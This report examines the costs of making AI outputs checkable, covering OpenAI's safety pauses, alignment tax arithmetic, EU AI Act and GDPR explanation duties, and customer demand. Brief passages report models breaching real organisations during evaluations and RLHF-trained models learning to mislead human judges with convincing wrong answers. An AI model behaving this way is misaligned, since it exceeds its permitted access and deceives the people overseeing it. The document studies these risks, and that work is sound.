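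OpenAI also withholds some of its models' abilities. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, and it uses *classifiers*, separate models that detect and help block attempts to get dangerous assistance. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. Users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk may also be refused help with a wider range of requests that could be used for good or harm.

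In Leike's terms, the pauses are time-to-deployment taxes and the refusals are performance taxes on particular capabilities. Developers try to keep performance taxes low. OpenAI reports that, compared with earlier models, Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### Incidents, thresholds and product benefits

OpenAI accepted most of these costs after something had gone wrong or a model had reached a threshold. The Hugging Face attack harmed another company and made the danger hard to dismiss, and OpenAI had already committed to stronger safeguards for any model that reached the Critical threshold. With the legibility tax, however, nobody appears to have traced a major incident to a solution that people couldn't check, and no developer appears to have set a minimum level of legibility for release.

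Checkability training would make a model less accurate for as long as people used it, and perhaps on every kind of problem the training covered. By contrast, a pause is temporary, and limits on cyber capabilities make little difference to someone who uses Astra to edit a report.

Other safety methods spread because they made products better. Pachocki says that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to general AI progress. His examples are training on human feedback, which was key to early AI assistants, and trace monitoring, which became possible when developers built reasoning models. Checkability training could spread for a similar reason if customers would pay for solutions their staff could verify.

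These explanations are based on a small number of cases, mostly from one company within a few months. OpenAI wrote many of the accounts itself and had an interest in looking careful after an embarrassing incident. Still, the pauses are strong evidence against the idea that a leading developer will never give up speed for safety.

### When competitors don't pay

A developer may refuse to make a sacrifice unless its competitors do too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

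Anthropic did slow some of its work six months later, after its models breached three real organisations during evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It did so even after weakening its general commitment, although a brief, partial pause sacrifices much less than stopping development.

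In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike gives an older example of what can happen when competitors impose fewer safety restrictions. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that also made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. The example fits his argument that users will switch, but it doesn't show how many switched because of the restrictions.

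Leike points out that even a developer without rivals has a reason to avoid a method with a high tax, since customers will pay less for a worse model and delays postpone revenue.

### When a weaker method prevents more harm

A weak oversight method may do more good than a strong one that few developers adopt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems would cause 1,000 serious failures a year if no developer used either method. The strong method prevents 80% of failures in the systems that use it but makes them less accurate, and only developers whose systems account for 5% of the failures adopt it. The weak method prevents 20% and barely reduces accuracy, and developers whose systems account for 70% of the failures adopt it. The strong method then prevents 40 failures a year, and the weak one prevents 140.

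| Method | Failures in adopters' systems without it | Share prevented | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Weak | 700 | 20% | 140 |

The strong method is four times as effective as the weak method wherever developers use it, so the weak method prevents more failures if it covers more than four times as many. In this example it covers 14 times as many. The strong method would have to cover 17.5% of all failures to prevent as many as the weak method does.

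Research on lowering the strong method's tax would help more than research on making it more effective. Lowering the tax enough to double the method's coverage, from 5% to 10%, would prevent 40 more failures, while making the method 90% effective would prevent only 5 more.

The calculation depends on the share of failures that a method covers, which may differ greatly from its share of users. Suppose developers used the strong method for only 5% of AI work, but that work would otherwise cause half of all serious failures. The method would then prevent 400 failures, far more than the weak method. However, the developers most willing to accept lower performance may already be the most careful. If their systems would otherwise cause only 1% of the failures, the strong method would prevent just 8.

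Customers could also leave. If developers using the strong method lost half their business to developers using neither method, and failures were proportional to business, the strong method would prevent 20 failures instead of 40. A method that lowers performance is therefore most useful where failures would be severe and users can't easily switch to something less safe.

### An exception for alignment research

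Leike would tolerate a much larger tax on AI systems that do alignment research, since those systems don't have to win customers. In his example, the tax raises the cost of alignment work from 1% to 11% of the cost of a new AI system. This assumes that each generation of AI needs about the same amount of alignment work relative to its cost.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* adds the condition that the tax on the next generation must not be much higher, or the taxes will compound. For instance, if the cost multiplied by 11 again, the 11% would become 121%, and aligning the system would cost more than building it.

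Leike also considers a case where researchers need to find one solution that works for all future systems. The tax then matters only if it makes the search unaffordable. Suppose the search would cost $1 billion without a tax and people could raise $50 billion for it (again, invented numbers). They could afford a tenfold increase but not a hundredfold one.

Both calculations assume that money can make up for the tax. If a checkable model can't solve a research problem however many times it tries, more computing won't help. Speed also matters. Leike warns that if alignment research fell behind capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which would be very hard to coordinate.

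A developer might also not keep its automated alignment researcher separate from its other systems. Pachocki writes that OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, but he considers automated research necessary for staying at the frontier too. A slower, easier-to-check model for alignment work could compete for computing power with a faster one that improves capabilities. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI would give alignment priority. When its new security rules stopped many Astra workloads in August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the approved environments first.

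Legibility would be especially valuable in an AI that does alignment research, because people would have to judge work they might not have been able to do themselves. But before using checkability training on such a model, a developer would need to show that the training also works on problems nobody has solved.

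## Whether law and customers will pay for checkable outputs

AI developers could have another reason to accept a legibility tax if laws or customers required checkable outputs. European and American laws already make companies give reasons for some automated decisions, but the main ones don't require outputs that a weaker checker can verify.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans and refuses an application. The bank meets a *duty to explain* by giving the applicant its reasons, such as that her expenses are too close to her income. A *duty to produce checkable outputs* would also require the output to let someone less capable than the model tell whether the refusal was right. Many such decisions have no agreed right answer to check against, and lawmakers have mostly tried to help people understand and challenge these decisions instead.

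### Who owes what to whom

The EU's AI Act places duties on *providers*, which develop AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them. If a bank buys a scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, places duties on *controllers*, which decide why and how to use personal data.

| Rule | Who owes the duty, and to whom | What they owe | Would an explanation written afterwards be enough? |
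|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | No, the duty covers design and instructions before use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to deployer, for the staff who oversee the system | Means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | Not alone, because staff must be able to step in while the system runs |
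| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person whose data it used | The procedure and principles it actually applied | Yes, if it describes what really happened |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to applicant | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Yes, if the reasons are the real ones |

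### The EU AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 cover *high-risk* systems, including those that assess people for credit, jobs or school places. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and what could affect it. They must also describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable".

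A provider could probably comply even if nobody can verify its model's individual outputs, as long as the deployer knows what a score means and how far to trust it. The article may even discourage providers from accepting a legibility tax. Buyers who compare two models' instructions will see which model is less accurate, but providers don't have to publish any measure of how easily people can catch a model's mistakes.

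Article 14 comes closer to requiring checkable outputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, detect unexpected performance and override it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. But this awareness doesn't help much if the output contains nothing an overseer can check.

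Remote biometric identification is the only kind of system whose individual outputs must be verified. When such a system identifies someone, for instance from a camera image, the deployer can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The deployer's staff must do the checking, and the system doesn't have to present its matches in a particular form. Staff can do this because people can compare two faces without any explanation from the system.

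Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer can write the explanation after the decision, and *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) classes the article as a demand for later justifications of single decisions.

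The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR's equivalent covers decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, partly because it is secondary to the GDPR right.

### Postponed dates and exempt systems

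Most of these duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Delays in writing technical standards and guidance contributed to the postponement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

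Article 86's start date is less clear. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Read literally, the text means Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that it has nothing to explain until then.

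Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system already in use when the new rules start is exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly. A private bank that installs a scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might never have to meet these duties, although the GDPR would still apply. Public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

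Providers also decide, at least at first, whether an exemption applies. Kowalski (2026) lists several exemptions in *AI Act*, including one for systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. A developer could try to design its product to fit one of them to avoid the burden of oversight.

### The Austrian credit score

The most demanding of these duties comes from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known in court as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

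The Vienna court hearing the case wanted CK to be able to check any explanation she received. Its expert proposed giving her the data about her, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, CK could have tested whether the agency had really used that formula.

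The Court of Justice of the European Union gave her a right to a different explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The controller must concisely and intelligibly explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

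This is close to a duty of faithfulness. An invented argument for the same refusal would breach that duty, however convincing it was. But CK has to take the explanation largely on trust. The Court held that she can check whether the data about her are correct, but it didn't give her the means the expert had proposed for checking the explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the right as an account that lets people check and contest a result. I agree that it lets people contest a result, but I think the description slightly overstates how well they can check one.

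If the controller claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

Someone with access to the model can test the explanation that the Court suggested. If the agency claims that another €200 of monthly income would have changed the outcome, an inspector can enter the higher income and check. But even if the claim is true, other factors may also have influenced the outcome. An inspector who varied only income would have missed the hidden signals of nationality in Google DeepMind's loan experiment.

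The ruling could still lower AI performance. The Court held that complexity doesn't excuse a controller from explaining its decisions, so a lender that can't work out how its most accurate model reaches a decision may have to use a simpler one. It is unclear whether any lender has done this because of the ruling. The rules may also change, because in August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a second omnibus law that would amend the GDPR.

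### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons when they refuse credit. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* adds that lenders remain responsible for providing these reasons when another company supplies the model.

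As in Europe, the lender can write its reasons afterwards, and they have to be the real ones, but they don't have to be checkable. The commentary allows a lender to write just "length of residence", without explaining how or why this counted against the applicant. The applicant can use that notice to correct a wrong date, but not to judge whether the model's assessment of her was sensible.

The duty appears to have survived recent changes to Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, amended the regulation in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, and none of them concerns notices of reasons. One removes the provisions that supported liability for *disparate impact*, which means harming a protected group without intending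 to. Lenders therefore have less reason to check whether a model has picked up a hidden signal of nationality.

### Whether explanation tools satisfy these duties

Companies often generate explanations with a separate tool after the model has decided. SHAP, for example, attributes a share of the output to each input. For a refused loan, it might attribute most of the refusal to high expenses and a little to a short employment record. These tools leave the model unchanged, so they impose no legibility tax.

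*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* scores such tools against the Act and finds that those with strong faithfulness and robustness tend to rank near the top. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), however, argues that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current explanations of single decisions unless the developer also asserts that the model's decision rule is simple or that the explanation holds for similar cases. It considers these explanations unsuitable for auditing and regulation, including under the AI Act.

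These findings can both be right, because one tool can be better than another without being good enough. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that don't agree, which makes things difficult for a regulator. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that people justify their choice of measure by the setting in which they will use the explanation. Without such a rule, a company could choose whichever measure made its explanations look best.

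Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 do even less to make individual outputs checkable, because they require audits of developers rather than of answers. A developer could pass an audit while selling a model whose solutions nobody can follow.

### When a customer would pay

A customer can prefer checkable work even if no law requires it. Suppose a firm needs 100 answers and can choose between two models. One is right 80% of the time, but the firm's staff can't spot its mistakes. The other is right 60% of the time, and staff can check its answers. Checking an answer costs $2, and staff catch 90% of the mistakes without rejecting any correct answers. Redoing an answer by hand costs $20 and always succeeds. The accuracies come from OpenAI's experiment, but the other numbers are invented.

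The accurate model leaves 20 mistakes. The checkable model makes 40, of which staff catch 36 and miss 4. Checking costs $200 and redoing the 36 costs $720. The total then depends on how much harm a missed mistake does:

| Cost of each missed mistake | Accurate model | Checkable model | All by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $400 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $100 | $2,000 | $1,320 | $2,000 |
| $500 | $10,000 | $2,920 | $2,000 |

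The checkable model is the cheapest option only when a missed mistake costs between about $58 and $270. At $100, the firm could pay up to $6.80 more per answer for it. Below that range, mistakes cost too little to be worth catching, and above it the firm should do the work itself. If the firm's staff can't do the work but can still check it, the last column no longer applies and the checkable model is worth much more. Scalable oversight is meant for this situation, but few customers are in it yet.

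### What customers have bought

Lawyers have a strong reason to want checkable outputs, because courts punish them for mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and its answer was yes.

But a lawyer can check whether a case exists by looking it up, so this kind of demand doesn't require a model to reason differently. It favours tools that link their claims to sources, which legal publishers sell. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they gave false or wrongly sourced information in 17% to 33% of responses. Some answers cited a real case that didn't support the claim. The error rates will have changed since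 2024, but a reader who sees a link may still feel less need to check the source.

Software provides a clearer example of a customer buying a formal guarantee. The German company AbsInt sells CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions and comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen adopted it for the control software of emergency generators at nuclear power plants. People wrote CompCert and its proof, so this isn't evidence about AI outputs, but it suggests that buyers want formal guarantees where a failure would be disastrous and a regulator has to approve the product.

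In medicine and finance, the evidence is mostly about what people say they want. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, campaigned for the right to explanation in Article 86. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must let consumers effectively challenge decisions about matters such as credit and insurance. This political demand doesn't show that consumers would accept a worse or more expensive service in exchange for explanations.

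People often choose accuracy when researchers ask them to trade it off against explainability. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) found that people wanted AI decisions they could understand, especially when the stakes were high, but generally put accuracy first when they had to choose. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) put similar choices to two citizens' juries in England. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare but gave explanations at least as much weight in other areas.

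Missed mistakes can do the most harm in healthcare, so this result is discouraging for anyone who expects high stakes to create demand for legibility. However, both studies asked about understanding a decision, and neither offered the choice of a less accurate system whose mistakes a doctor would catch. A patient might still prefer that system, because the final diagnosis could be more accurate.

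None of this evidence shows that customers pay more for AI outputs because they are checkable. Buyers of legal research tools and verified software pay for the whole product, so their purchases don't show how much they value checkability.

### Explanations that persuade

Customers who pay for explanations may still choose misleading ones. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes plausibility, which means seeming reasonable to a reader, from faithfulness, and warns that an unfaithful explanation of a legal decision can suggest principled reasoning while hiding bias. A customer can judge plausibility by reading an explanation, but testing whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning takes experiments on the model.

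In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had participants judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and the combined accuracy of person and system was no better than when the system showed only its confidence. A vendor who measured only how often customers accepted the system's advice would have considered the explanations a success.

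Training on people's approval can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human feedback and then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. On questions about long passages, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often than they did before the training. Customers who can't check what they buy would put similar pressure on developers by rewarding whichever product convinces them.

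But explanations don't always have this effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to solve a maze with an AI system's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation showed the system's proposed route, people followed wrong advice less often than when they saw only its answer. Noticing that a route goes through a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were harder to check helped less.

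The maze is an unusually favourable case because the explanation is almost a proof, but it still suggests how a careful buyer should compare products. Customer ratings of an explanation would mostly measure how persuasive it is. A hospital or law firm could instead plant known mistakes in a sample of outputs from competing products, have its own staff review them, and buy the product whose mistakes the staff catch most often. It would also need to count how many correct outputs the staff reject.
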